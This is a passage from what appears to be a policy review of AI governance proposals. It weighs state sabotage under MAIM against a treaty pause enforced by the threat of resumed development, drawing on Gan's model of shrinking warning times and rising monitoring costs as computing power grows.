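MAIM's supporters can reply that their plan relies on sabotage rather than retaliation, and that waiting is safe again if sabotage reliably stops the rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that states could get better at both seeing what rivals are doing and sabotaging it. But planting malware in a rival's data centres looks a lot like preparing for war. Each state would also have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack, at a time when criminals are using AI to break into computers more often.

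Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so sabotage between the United States and China would be far more dangerous. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort within an agreement, as in MIRI's draft, than as a substitute for one.

A treaty could rely on the gentler threat that if one side cheats, the other will resume development. Gan examines how long this threat could sustain a pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months at the start but less than six after two years. Inspectors would have to watch more closely to make up for the shorter warning, and after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth to at least one country. Halving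 the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make cooperation unworkable from the first day.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is a serious problem for any long pause. *Plan A* would pause for five years, and *A Narrow Path* would need its halt to last 20 years. Some analyses are more hopeful about what governments would choose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium, and Gan also finds that both countries gain from a pause if they can trust it.

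Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. MIRI's draft would let its Executive Council cap chip production, and a strict enough cap would stop the warning time in Gan's model from shrinking. Better algorithms could still shorten it, which gives MIRI another reason to restrict research on them. If a halt left chip factories running at full speed, inspections would need to keep getting cheaper for as long as the halt lasted.
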